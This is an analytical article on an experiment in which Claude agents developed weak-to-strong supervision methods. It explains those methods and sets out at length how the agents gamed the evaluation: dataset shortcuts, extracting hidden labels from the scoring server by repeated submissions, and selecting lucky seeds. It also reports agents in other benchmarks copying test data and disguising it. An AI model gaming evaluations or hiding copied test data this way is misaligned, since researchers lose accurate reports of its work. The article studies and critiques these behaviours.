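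That calculation covers only luck. An agent can raise its score much further by repeatedly training on the output of its luckiest model, or by using the scoring server to work out the correct answers. Some agents did both, and Anthropic says it disqualified the gamed entries it found. The best method would probably score below 0.97 on fresh chat data, but still far above 0.23.

The comparison also involved only two people, and another pair might have tuned the methods better or worse. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers for a later comparison, but they could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. In its survey of similar experiments, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the April result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which is a roughly accurate description.

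Most importantly, the April experiment covered only one problem, and that problem came with an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without one. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one used in April, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on Claude, plus credits for running experiments. Both agents did all the engineering without help, but gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The original authors rejected both agents' papers.

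## How the methods Claude found work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail and outline the code for each. Each method needs a way to estimate which of the teacher's labels are reliable. It can use the teacher's confidence about each pair of replies, or compare the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions.

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the student | What the student trains on |
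|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Internal activations, and how its answers change when the two replies swap places | The teacher's labels, with the more trustworthy ones repeated, then its own consistency |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Its opinion of each pair before any finetuning | Corrected labels |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Which examples it represents as similar | The half of the teacher's labels that best fit those similarities |
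| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing | The teacher's confident labels, then all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much it learns from each example | Labels from copies of itself, with the doubtful ones softened |

### Starting with the confident labels

In machine learning, a curriculum is the order in which a model trains on examples, usually from easier to harder. Claude's two-phase curriculum is the simplest of the five methods. It sorts the pairs of replies by the teacher's confidence in its labels and splits them in half.

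In the first phase, the student trains on the confident half twice. In the second, it trains on all the data three times at half the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. In total, it trains on each confident label five times and every other label three times.

If the teacher makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure, the first phase gives the student a mostly correct idea of the task. The smaller steps afterwards make it harder for the teacher's mistakes to undo what the student has learned. The student still needs the rest of the data because the confident half probably contains the easier cases. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles in 2023, using the correct answers, the models improved on average but not on the hardest puzzles.

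The method's full name is "MDL Curriculum". MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle from information theory that favours whichever explanation allows the shortest description of the data. Regular patterns shorten a description and random noise doesn't, so the idea is that confident labels belong to the regular part of the data. But the code uses only the teacher's confidence and never measures a description length.

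This method's success is puzzling, because one of the human-tuned baselines also trained the student on confident labels and scored no higher than 0.23. Burns and colleagues had tried something similar, keeping only the 5 to 20% of labels in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped being useful at around 70 to 80%. A teacher with half a billion parameters may well be around 60% accurate on chat preference. That would explain why confidence is useful here, but not why Claude's version did so much better than the humans'. The obvious difference is the second phase, but Wen and colleagues give no score for either phase on its own.

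### Selecting examples with the student's help

Overlap density also picks out half of the training data, but it consults the student as well as the teacher. It runs each example through the pretrained student and saves the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the example inside the model. Examples that the student treats as similar have embeddings close to each other. The method then scores each example on four measures:

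- Whether a simple classifier, trained on the embeddings and teacher's labels of other examples, would predict this example's label.
- How many of the examples with the closest embeddings have the same label from the teacher.
- How close those neighbours are, so that an unusual example scores low.
- Whether the teacher was moderately confident. The ideal is a probability of about 89% for one of the answers, on the theory that the teacher may be using a shortcut if it is more certain and guessing if it is less certain.

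The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them up with different weights, and keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, with equal numbers of each answer. The student trains only on the teacher's labels for these examples. For instance, if the teacher prefers the first reply in a pair but the second in eight of the ten most similar pairs, the method will probably drop the original pair.

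The name "overlap density" comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), where it has a more specific meaning. There, it is the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can recognise and a hard pattern that only the student can. In the paper's theory, these examples are the most useful for training. For example, a reply might be rude and also contain a subtle factual error. The teacher correctly marks it as the worse reply because it is rude. After many such examples, the student can learn that subtle errors also go with worse replies, and can then judge polite replies with errors in them, where the teacher would only be guessing.

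Shin and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen teacher and a Llama 3 8B student. The student generally became more accurate as they raised the share of overlapping examples in its training data. To find overlapping examples, they first set aside the ones on which the teacher had low confidence, since those probably contained only hard patterns. They then searched the rest for examples whose representations were most similar to those of the set-aside ones.

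Claude's version never makes this comparison with the hard examples, so it resembles the 2024 method less than its name suggests. It is closer to an experiment by EleutherAI, which trained two kinds of probe to predict the teacher's labels from the student's activations. One used logistic regression, a simple classifier, and the other used the labels of the 50 nearest neighbours. EleutherAI then dropped the 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most with the teacher. This worked less well than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Claude used both signals, added two more and dropped half the data, on a different task with a different student. Any of these changes might explain the better result.

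### Softening the labels that teach little

The epiplexity method keeps all the examples but weakens some of the labels. It first replaces the teacher's labels with new ones. One copy of the student trains on the teacher's labels for half of the data and then labels the other half, while another copy does the reverse. Every example therefore gets its new label from a model that has not trained on it, and so cannot have memorised any mistake the teacher made on it.

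Next, another copy of the student trains on these new labels. The method records the copy's loss on each example, a measure of how far its prediction is from the label, the first and last time it meets that example:

epiplexity = first loss − last loss

A large drop is supposed to mean that the example follows a pattern the student can learn, while a drop near zero suggests noise. The 60% of examples with the largest drops keep their new labels. The method moves the others towards 0.5, which would mean that either reply is equally likely to be better:

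final label = (1 − ε) × new label + ε × 0.5

Within the bottom 40% of examples, the amount of softening, ε, rises from 0 at the top to 1 at the very bottom. Based on the outline of the code, ε seems to be the square of how far down this group an example is. An example at the 20th percentile is halfway down, so ε would be 0.5², or 0.25, and a label of 0.9 would become 0.8. At the very bottom, the label becomes 0.5, which favors neither reply. Finally, a fresh copy of the student trains on all the adjusted labels, seeing each pair of replies in both orders.

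*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues) introduced the word "epiplexity" in January 2026, three months before Anthropic published its experiment. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a model with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, leaving out anything that looks random to that model. The paper's simplest estimate takes the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtracts the finished model's loss on the same example, and adds up the differences. Claude's score, which Claude uses to judge a single label instead of a whole dataset, is roughly one term of that sum.

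However, a low score can mean two different things. Finzi and colleagues explain that the sum is small for random data, because the loss never falls, but also for very simple data, because the loss falls quickly and then levels off. Similarly, if the student could already tell which of two replies was better, its loss started low and could not drop much. Claude's method would then soften a label that was probably correct. It can also fail to soften a wrong label, because the loss on that label drops a lot if the student memorises it. These mistakes might be why the method scored lowest of the five, but Wen and colleagues do not report testing this.

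### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule

The EM posterior method can also overturn the teacher's label. It estimates which reply is probably better from the teacher's label, how often the teacher is wrong, and the student's earlier prediction.

To get the student's prediction, the method prompts the pretrained model to choose between the two replies, A and B, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. Three wordings in two orders give six answers. The method records each answer as a margin, the log probability of A minus the log probability of B. It then turns these margins into a prior, the probability that A is better before taking the teacher's label into account.

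As an invented example, suppose the student's prior for A is 0.7 and the teacher says B. Suppose also that the teacher says B in 40% of the cases where A is really better and in 60% of the cases where B is. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that A is better once the teacher's label is included:

P(A | teacher says B) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61

A is still more likely than B, with a posterior probability of 0.61, so the method corrects the label to A. If the student's prior were 0.5, favoring neither answer, the posterior for A would be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the teacher's label of B would stand.

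With a better teacher, the student's prior would have to be stronger to change the label. If the teacher labeled only 10% of true-A cases and 90% of true-B cases as B, a prior of 0.7 for A would give a posterior of about 0.21, and the label would remain B. When the teacher is equally reliable for both answers, the label changes only if the student's prior for the other answer is higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the teacher's labels carry no information, the posterior equals the prior.

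The method estimates the teacher's error rates without any correct answers. It assumes the student's priors are about right and looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher labels 50% of cases B when the prior for A is 0.5, and 46% when the prior is 0.7. If its error rates are the same in both groups, it must be labeling 40% of true-A cases and 60% of true-B cases as B, since no other combination fits both figures.

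Claude's method also lets the error rates differ from pair to pair, depending on the teacher's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the student's answers varied with the wording and order, and whether the student agreed with the teacher. The method can therefore give little weight to the teacher's answer when the teacher's confidence is low and the student consistently gives a different answer.

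EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard way of estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Here, the correct labels would reveal the teacher's error rates, and the error rates would help to work out the correct labels. The method runs two rounds. In each round, it trains the student on the current posteriors, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the error rates, and then recalculates the posteriors. After training, the student judges new pairs on its own.

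The method's weakness is that its priors come from the student. If the student is confidently wrong about a pair, the method may turn a correct label into an incorrect one. The priors also provide little information when they are weak, as Anthropic found when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.

Since the 1970s, statisticians have estimated the error rates of unreliable judges without knowing the correct answers. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) applied the approach to machine learning problems in which several experts, who may disagree, label the same data, for instance because a definitive answer would be too expensive to obtain. Claude's method has only one labeller, so the student has to serve as the second.

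Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had also tried something very similar in preliminary experiments for the 2023 paper. They multiplied the probabilities that teacher and student gave to each answer and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the student gives A a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the combined probability is 0.28/0.46, or 0.61, the same as in the example above. This approach did better than plain finetuning on two language tasks but worse than the confidence loss. The main difference is that OpenAI's version used the teacher's probabilities without adjustment, whereas Claude's method estimates how reliable they are.

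Wen and colleagues remark that modelling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant but still do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions. They see this as a reason to doubt that agents need good research taste, as opposed to a wide range of ideas to try.

### Training for consistency

The method that scored 0.93 is based on the rule that a judge should prefer the same reply whichever one it reads first. Language models often break this rule, for example by favouring whatever comes first. As a formula, the rule is:

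p(A > B) = 1 − p(B > A)

Here p(A > B) is the probability the model gives to A being better when it reads A first, and p(B > A) is the probability it gives to B being better when it reads B first. A model that gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first should give B a 20% chance when B comes first. An agent can check this without knowing which reply is better.

The method begins with a technique called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed for yes-or-no questions. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activations. They then trained a probe to turn these activations into the probability that each version was true. The probe had no correct answers to learn from. Instead, its training minimised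 this loss:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The left-hand part penalises the probe when its two probabilities do not add up to 1. With this part alone, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand part pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers.

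Claude's method trains a CCS probe on each of the student's layers, using the activations for both orders of each pair of replies, and keeps the layer whose probe has the lowest loss. The probe sorts the pairs into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the one where A is better, because reversing all the probe's answers would leave the loss unchanged. The method therefore chooses the version that agrees with the teacher on most examples, which should work as long as the probe and the teacher both do better than chance.

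The method then uses the probe to weight each of the teacher's labels. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their confidence scores. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the weight is the lower score multiplied by a small number. Suppose the teacher prefers A with a confidence of 0.6 and the probe has a confidence of 0.9. If the probe also prefers A, the weight is 0.9. If it prefers B and the small number is, say, 0.1, the weight is 0.06. The method then draws a new training set in which labels with higher weights appear more often, and the student trains on it once, with each pair in both orders.

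After this, the student stops learning from labels altogether and trains only on its own consistency, by means of an evolution strategy. This is a form of trial and error. The method makes a small random change to some of the student's parameters, tries the opposite change as well, and moves the parameters towards whichever works better. It does this repeatedly, measuring the results on 200 training pairs without labels. For each pair, the score is:

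(1 − |p(A > B) − (1 − p(B > A))|) × |2p(A > B) − 1|

The left factor is the student's consistency, and the right factor is its confidence. Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and gives B a 30% chance when B comes first. Its consistency is 0.9 and its confidence is 0.6, so it scores 0.54. A student that gives whichever reply comes first a 90% chance scores only 0.16, because its two answers contradict each other. A student that always answers 50% is perfectly consistent but scores 0, because its confidence is 0.

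To judge a new pair, the student reads it in both orders and averages the results, just as a CCS probe averages its answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. In the example above, this gives A a probability of (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75. The method repeats the whole procedure 16 times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. For each pair, it then discards the highest and lowest 15% of the predictions and averages the rest.

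A student can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, a student that always prefers the longer reply, or always prefers the worse one, gives the same verdict in either order and could get the highest possible score. The consistency training therefore works only if the earlier training on the teacher's labels has taught the student roughly the right thing.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with learning from a weak teacher. In OpenAI's 2023 tests on reward modelling, the model scored each reply separately, and the difference between the scores determined the probability. Swapping the replies reverses that difference, so the consistency rule always holds. In the April experiment, the student read both replies together and could be biased towards one position. Claude's method may have gained partly by correcting this bias and partly by averaging 16 models,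 which usually improves accuracy. Both steps would probably also help a model trained on the correct answers. If the ceiling model had neither advantage, the PGR of 0.93 overstates how much the student learned from the teacher's labels.

The contribution of the CCS loss is also uncertain. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a later critique, suggests that the consistency part of the loss may not be very important, and that much of CCS's performance comes from pairing opposite answers and applying standard unsupervised learning. Claude's method keeps the pairing and adds a separate round of consistency training, but Wen and colleagues do not report how much each part adds to the score.

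### How new are the ideas?

Most of the techniques in these methods were already known. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), published three years before OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, covers modeling how labels get switched (as the EM method does), giving some examples more weight than others (as the consistency method does), and training only on selected examples (as overlap density does). It also describes earlier work that used EM to estimate a network's parameters and the label noise together.

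The combinations look newer, especially using a CCS probe to check the teacher's labels and then an evolution strategy to make the student consistent. The agents were also enterprising in taking a dataset-comparison measure from a paper a few months old and applying it to individual labels. But a researcher who works on noisy labels would recognise most of what the agents did.

Wen and colleagues call most of the ideas "very intuitive and simple". They describe a few as "alien" and give overlap density as their example. That is hard to reconcile with earlier work, since Shin and colleagues had already published the name and EleutherAI had already tested the two main signals. The team may have meant only that they would not have thought of this combination, or would not have expected it to work. They also say that they could still understand all the agents' ideas, and that understanding and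 checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if future agents aim only for high scores.

The agents got high scores from ideas similar to ones that had disappointed people before. Besides confidence filtering and multiplied probabilities, Burns and colleagues had tried losses designed for noisy labels and training the student to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. None of these consistently beat the best simple methods. But the team cautioned that they had not fully tuned each method and that some might work with better tuning. The April agents had 800 hours for that kind of tuning and could check their progress against the correct answers at any time.

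OpenAI's researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they set aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets until later. This made them less likely to choose a method that worked only on the models and datasets they had used to develop it. The April agents had no such restriction on the chat task, so their scores may depend more on the particular models and data.

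### The method that scored 0.97

The headline result of 0.97 came from a method other than these five. Wen and colleagues mention that method again when they test two of the agents' ideas on math and coding, but they do not name it or explain how it works. The code repository does not seem to identify it either, since SourcePulse's summary of the documentation lists only baselines among the included methods.

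The best method could be a refinement of the one that scored 0.93, a combination of several methods, or something different. Without a description of it, other researchers cannot rerun it on fresh data or work out how much the teacher's labels, the student's own knowledge, and repeated use of the scoring server each contributed to its score.

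## How the Claude instances gamed the evaluation

A high PGR should mean that a method taught the student something through the weak teacher's labels, or brought out something the student already knew. Some agents in the April experiment raised their PGR without doing either. On math and coding, they got the answers from patterns in the datasets or by running the programs. They also got information about the answers from the scoring server. This could work on any of the three tasks, including chat preference, where they reached 0.97.

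### Shortcuts on math and coding

In math verification, the student is supposed to learn from the teacher's imperfect labels to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. If five solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 7, the three ending in 12 are probably correct, since correct solutions all agree and mistakes often lead to different wrong answers. According to Anthropic, the agent skipped the teacher and told the student to always choose the most common answer.

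Researchers often use the same trick legitimately to get better math answers out of a model. In this test, though, the information came from whoever or whatever wrote the solutions, so a high PGR would not measure learning from a weak teacher. The trick also fails when there is only one solution to judge, or when most solutions contain the same mistake.

The programs in the coding task came from several language models. Wen and colleagues report that an agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Suppose two models each wrote half of the programs, and 80% of the first model's programs were correct but only 30% of the second's. Labelling all of the first model's programs correct and all of the second's incorrect would give 75% accuracy without checking whether any program works. The team had balanced the labels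 at each difficulty level, but that doesn't balance them for each model.

Agents also wrote unit tests, which are small checks that a program gives the right output for a given input, and ran the programs against them. Human programmers do this too, but the experiment used coding to stand in for tasks whose answers nobody can check independently. The tests bypassed both the teacher and the student, relying instead on Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge of what a correct program should do. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than either Qwen model.

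The same problem could have arisen on the chat preference task, because Claude could simply have read the replies and labelled them itself. Wen and colleagues do not report any agent doing this. In the August follow-up, Chen and colleagues banned training data derived from the agent's own knowledge.

Out-of-distribution tests did not expose the shortcuts, because such tests can only expose a shortcut that stops working on the new data. Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding datasets also did well on the out-of-distribution examples. This makes sense, since correct solutions to AIME problems also agree with one another, and a model that writes better programs for easy problems will probably do the same for hard ones.

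### Getting labels out of the scoring server

The server used the hidden ground-truth labels to calculate each PGR, so every score contained some information about them.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples. An agent submits its predictions, changes one from "True" to "False", and submits again. Accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points if "False" is correct and falls by the same amount if "True" is. If the ceiling model is 20 points more accurate than the teacher, PGR changes by 0.1/20, or 0.005. As long as the server returns an exact score, the agent can learn one label per extra submission from the direction of the change, without knowing the size of the test set or the accuracy gap.

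Wen and colleagues found that agents estimated their uncertainty about each test example, picked the five most uncertain ones and extracted their labels this way. These labels are the most useful because the agent's predictions for them are probably wrong about half the time. In the example above, five labels would correct two or three predictions and add only about 0.01 to the PGR, but an agent could continue indefinitely. To raise the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, it would have to correct 148 predictions, which would take about 300 extra submissions if half of the predictions it checked were wrong.

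Someone supervising a superhuman AI would have no such server to query, so a PGR raised by extracting labels is irrelevant to the problem the experiment studied.

### Picking lucky seeds

The agents also exploited the slight differences in score between runs of the same method with different random seeds. A method's PGR should reflect what another researcher would get by using it, and that researcher would not have the lucky seed.

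Suppose that chance variation in PGR has a standard deviation of 0.03 and an agent runs the same method 20 times. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run will score, on average, about 0.056 above the method's true PGR.

In what Wen and colleagues call an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Part of the chosen model's advantage may be real, but the rest is luck on those particular test examples, and the next generation can inherit some of that luck too. If each generation inherited all of it, three rounds of 20 runs would add about 0.17 to the PGR with no change to the method. The actual gain would be smaller because retraining would lose some of the luck.

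This is less serious than extracting labels, and human researchers do it too when they report only their best run. But the ground truth still influences the training, because the agent uses the correct answers to decide which model becomes the next teacher.

### Patches and submission limits

None of the five authors had predicted these hacks. When they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new, unexpected ways to game it.

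Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions to the server suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back.

But the agents need the score to make progress. With ten submissions in, say, 300 hours, an agent would get feedback once every 30 hours, although a finetuning run takes less than two. Even then, with the same standard deviation of 0.03, selecting the best of ten equally good runs would make it look about 0.046 better than it is.

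Rounding the scores has a similar drawback. If the server rounded PGR to the nearest 0.1, changing one prediction would usually reveal nothing, but an agent could no longer see a real improvement of 0.03.

### How far the 0.97 could be inflated

Anthropic says the hacks "don't invalidate our results" because it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents used the test set as a validation set, and disqualifying entries doesn't correct the bias this causes in the remaining scores.

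It is also hard to judge how thorough the detection was, because neither account gives the number of disqualified entries or explains how the team found them. Running unit tests is easy to spot in an agent's code, but it would be harder to notice that an agent had kept one of its settings because of a lucky score.

The 0.97 is a chat preference score, so the shortcuts on math and coding cannot have inflated it. The remaining concern is the scoring server. If all of the roughly 400 runs that fit into the agents' 800 hours had been equally good, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best run would look about 0.09 better than it was, and the true PGR would be around 0.88. The 0.09 estimate is too high because the runs were not equally good, and the weaker methods had little chance of coming first. However, the calculation also treats the runs as independent, whereas the agents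 chose each new experiment after seeing the scores of earlier ones.

That difference can be very large. An agent could submit 400 sets of coin flips as predictions for 1,000 test examples. Each set would be right about half the time, give or take a few points. The agent could then reverse every set that scored below 50%, so that all 400 were slightly better than chance, and take a majority vote on each example. The vote would be right on about 69% of the examples, although the agent would have learned nothing about chat replies and would be back at 50% on new ones. There is no sign that any agent did this, but because it is possible, a calculation about luck can't put an upper limit on the inflation, and one has to look at what the methods do.

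There is fairly good evidence that the method that scored 0.93 did not rely on gaming the evaluation. The published outline of its code uses no test labels, and it averages its seeds instead of picking the best one. An agent may have tuned some settings to the test set, such as the share of extreme predictions to discard, but the basic procedure is legitimate. There is no such outline for the method that scored 0.97. The main evidence that it is legitimate is that it also beat the human-tuned baselines when the team applied it to math and coding, where labels extracted from the chat test could not have helped.

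A fall of about 0.1 on fresh chat data would be unsurprising, but a fall to near the human score of 0.23 would mean the team had missed serious cheating. The team could have measured the fall by holding back a second set of chat comparisons and scoring the final method on it once. Machine-learning competitions often do this, showing entrants their scores on one part of the test data and using another part for the final ranking. Wen and colleagues instead recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, which is a harder test of a somewhat different question. If a method does worse on coding than on chat, the chat score may have been inflated, or the method may just suit chat better.

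### Deception or ordinary optimisation?

The Decoder wrote that the agents "repeatedly tried to manipulate the evaluation instead of actually solving the problem". This suggests they knew what the researchers wanted and chose to do something else. Anthropic also describes them as "trying to game our set-up".

Whether that is fair depends partly on the agents' instructions. Anthropic says it didn't tell them what to do beyond giving them the vague starting points and background information. Neither account prints the full prompt or quotes an agent's reasoning while it was gaming the test, so it is unclear whether the agents had been told, for instance, not to run the programs in the coding task. An agent with a computer and the goal of raising a score could easily think running them was a good idea.

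Label extraction is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the team had deliberately put the labels out of reach and an agent had to design a series of submissions solely to recover them. But deception also involves misleading someone, for example by telling the researchers that a gamed score came from a better training method. Wen and colleagues do not report this. The April evidence fits an agent that optimises the score it was given and pays too little attention to what the score is for.

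Whether the agent intended to cheat may not matter much for running a valid experiment. In its analysis of cheating in agent evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the designers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. By this definition, extracting labels is cheating whatever the agent was thinking. Intent matters more in deciding what to do next. Clearer instructions should help if the agent misunderstood the task, but not if it understood and extracted the labels anyway.

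### Agents that broke explicit rules

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), a benchmark published the month before Anthropic's experiment, gives better evidence on this because its instructions are public. It gave AI agents a small pretrained model, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, and asked them to train the model to score as high as possible on a particular test. One of the agents was Claude Opus 4.6, and one of the four models it had to train was Qwen3-4B-Base, the student in the April experiment. The prompt forbade the agents to train on the test's questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or finetune any model except the one provided.

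The agents generally showed that they understood these rules. In one run, Claude noticed that a ready-made chat version of its model was good at the task, reread the instructions and went back to the base model. Even so, an AI judge that read the code from each run found 23 cases of training on test data across five agents. Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 cases in 84 runs. Eight of those cases were on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

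Rank and colleagues describe cases that range from probable accidents to apparent concealment:

- GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the test data for BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, because the data's publisher had put it in a subset labelled "train".
- The same model noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. The rule had probably dropped out of the text it could still see.
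- Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave up on finetuning and submitted the ready-made chat model. A comment in its code said so openly.
- Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the names of the functions, while leaving the logic and test cases identical.

The renamed functions come closest to deception, and Rank and colleagues interpret them as an attempt to obscure the copying. But in another script, Opus 4.6 labelled two copied items as exact samples from the benchmark, in a code comment that any reader would see, which suggests it had no consistent plan to hide its cheating.

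The count of 23 is approximate. The judge worked from the code, and its instructions listed unclear overlap between training and test data as disallowed, so it may have flagged some honest mistakes. One of the Opus cases involved a public dataset that happened to contain problems derived from HumanEval. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also have missed some violations.

They also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, since Opus 4.6 had both the best average score and the most flags. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average, 21.6% against 23.2% for Opus, and no flags.

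Rules against specific cheats do seem to make some difference. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reran the same benchmark with Claude as the agent after removing those rules. The agent cheated in four of the five runs it lists, and in one the trained model reached 99.4% on HumanEval. The agent did not cheat in any of the four runs with the rules in place, and the best of those reached 67.7%. There were very few runs, and they differed in length and in the model being trained.

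Their main experiment was much larger and less encouraging. They built three prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. In one task, for example, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can look up an entity's past values instead of learning a pattern that would apply to new entities. The seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. When the prompt warned them against such shortcuts, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 78.9% to 73.3%.

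Some of this is arguably not cheating. A data scientist who saw the same users in both datasets might reasonably assume that future data would contain them too. Prasad and colleagues counted a submission as reward hacking even if the agent found the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. But the agents often knew that something was wrong. In every run that the judges agreed was hacked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted its result despite showing awareness of the shortcut, and in about a third of these runs it explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid.

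*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study in which 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. The study's author took this to mean that models often present exploits to themselves as legitimate problem-solving. The review also notes that agents sometimes cheat even when their reasoning mentions an instruction not to. Misunderstanding can't explain those cases, but the agents weren't necessarily trying to mislead a person.

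*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a September study of five agent benchmarks, found that the rate of reward hacking generally rose from one model release to the next. The increase was largest on SWEBench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. Of the 49 tasks that all the compared models had appeared to pass, Claude Opus 4.7 had hacked 12 and Claude Fable 5 had hacked 36. The researchers had not standardised the agents' access to the internet or to the history of the code, so differences in access may explain some of the increase.

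Some developers of automated training systems now build in safeguards against cheating from the start. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (October 2026) cites the cheating that Rank and colleagues found as the reason for its safeguards. Its agents cannot change the evaluation scripts, and the system keeps a digital fingerprint of every source of training data so that people can later check what a model was trained on. These measures make it harder to copy test questions unnoticed, but they don't stop an agent from resubmitting the same method until it gets a lucky score. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods, and most of it was this kind of resubmission.

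## The attempts to transfer the methods to new tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The agents developed their methods on one task, chat preference, with one pair of small Qwen models. Wen and colleagues then tested whether the methods work elsewhere. They applied two methods to math and coding with the same Qwen models, and they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained for release.

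### From chat to math and coding

Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to retune a method's settings when they moved it to a new task, but not to add or remove steps. The method that had scored 0.97 on chat scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic notes that 0.47 is still double the human baseline, so the best human-tuned method must have closed a little under a quarter of the gap on coding.

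The second method scored 0.75 on math, but Anthropic says it "made matters worse" on coding. Anthropic gives no figure for coding, but this presumably means the PGR was below zero, with the student less accurate than its teacher.

These results are encouraging for the best method, which had reached 0.97 after days of repeated scoring on chat and lost almost nothing on a task for which no agent had optimised it. The figures are slightly generous because the method was retuned, and Wen and colleagues don't say how many settings they tried or which examples they used to choose between them. The test also covered only two of the agents' many methods and used the same models as before.

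Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on math.

The EM posterior method, which corrects the teacher's labels by weighing them against the student's own predictions, can make the labels worse when those predictions are unreliable. Suppose that a teacher labels 60% of programs correctly, while the student's predictions are no better than chance but have 70% confidence. Because the student's predictions are unrelated to the truth, the teacher labels programs as correct equally often whether or not the student predicts that they are. The method assumes that the student's predictions are roughly right, so it treats the teacher's labels as random. It then replaces them with the student's predictions, and the share of correct labels drops from 60% to 50%. If the ceiling model is 80%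 accurate, a student that learns nothing from these labels and stays at 50% has a PGR of (50 − 60)/(80 − 60), or −0.5.

On math, where the student's first opinions are better, the same procedure would correct more labels than it spoils.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production test, Wen and colleagues used Sonnet 4, a dataset of chat replies compared for helpfulness, and the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The best of the configurations they tried improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which they describe as within the noise.

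They don't say who or what supplied the weak labels, what they compared the method with, how large the noise was, or how well the model would have done with ground-truth labels. Without this information, readers can't interpret the 0.5 points or convert them into a PGR to compare with the 0.78 or 0.97 from the Qwen experiments.

The method may have had an effect even though the result was within the noise. If the standard error of the difference was 0.5 points, the data would fit anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about one and a half. But taking the best of several configurations tends to make a useless method look slightly helpful.

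Wen and colleagues got the student's opinion of two replies by showing them to the pretrained model as options A and B and comparing the probabilities it gave to the single tokens "A" and "B". They attribute the poor result on the production data to these probabilities being too close together to correct many labels.

The arithmetic of the method supports this. The student can generally overrule the teacher only if its confidence exceeds the teacher's accuracy, so a student that prefers A with a probability of 0.52 cannot overrule a teacher that is right just 60% of the time. Weak preferences also make it hard to estimate how good the teacher is. If the student gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and the teacher picks each answer half the time, a 90% accurate teacher and a 60% accurate one would produce the same pattern.

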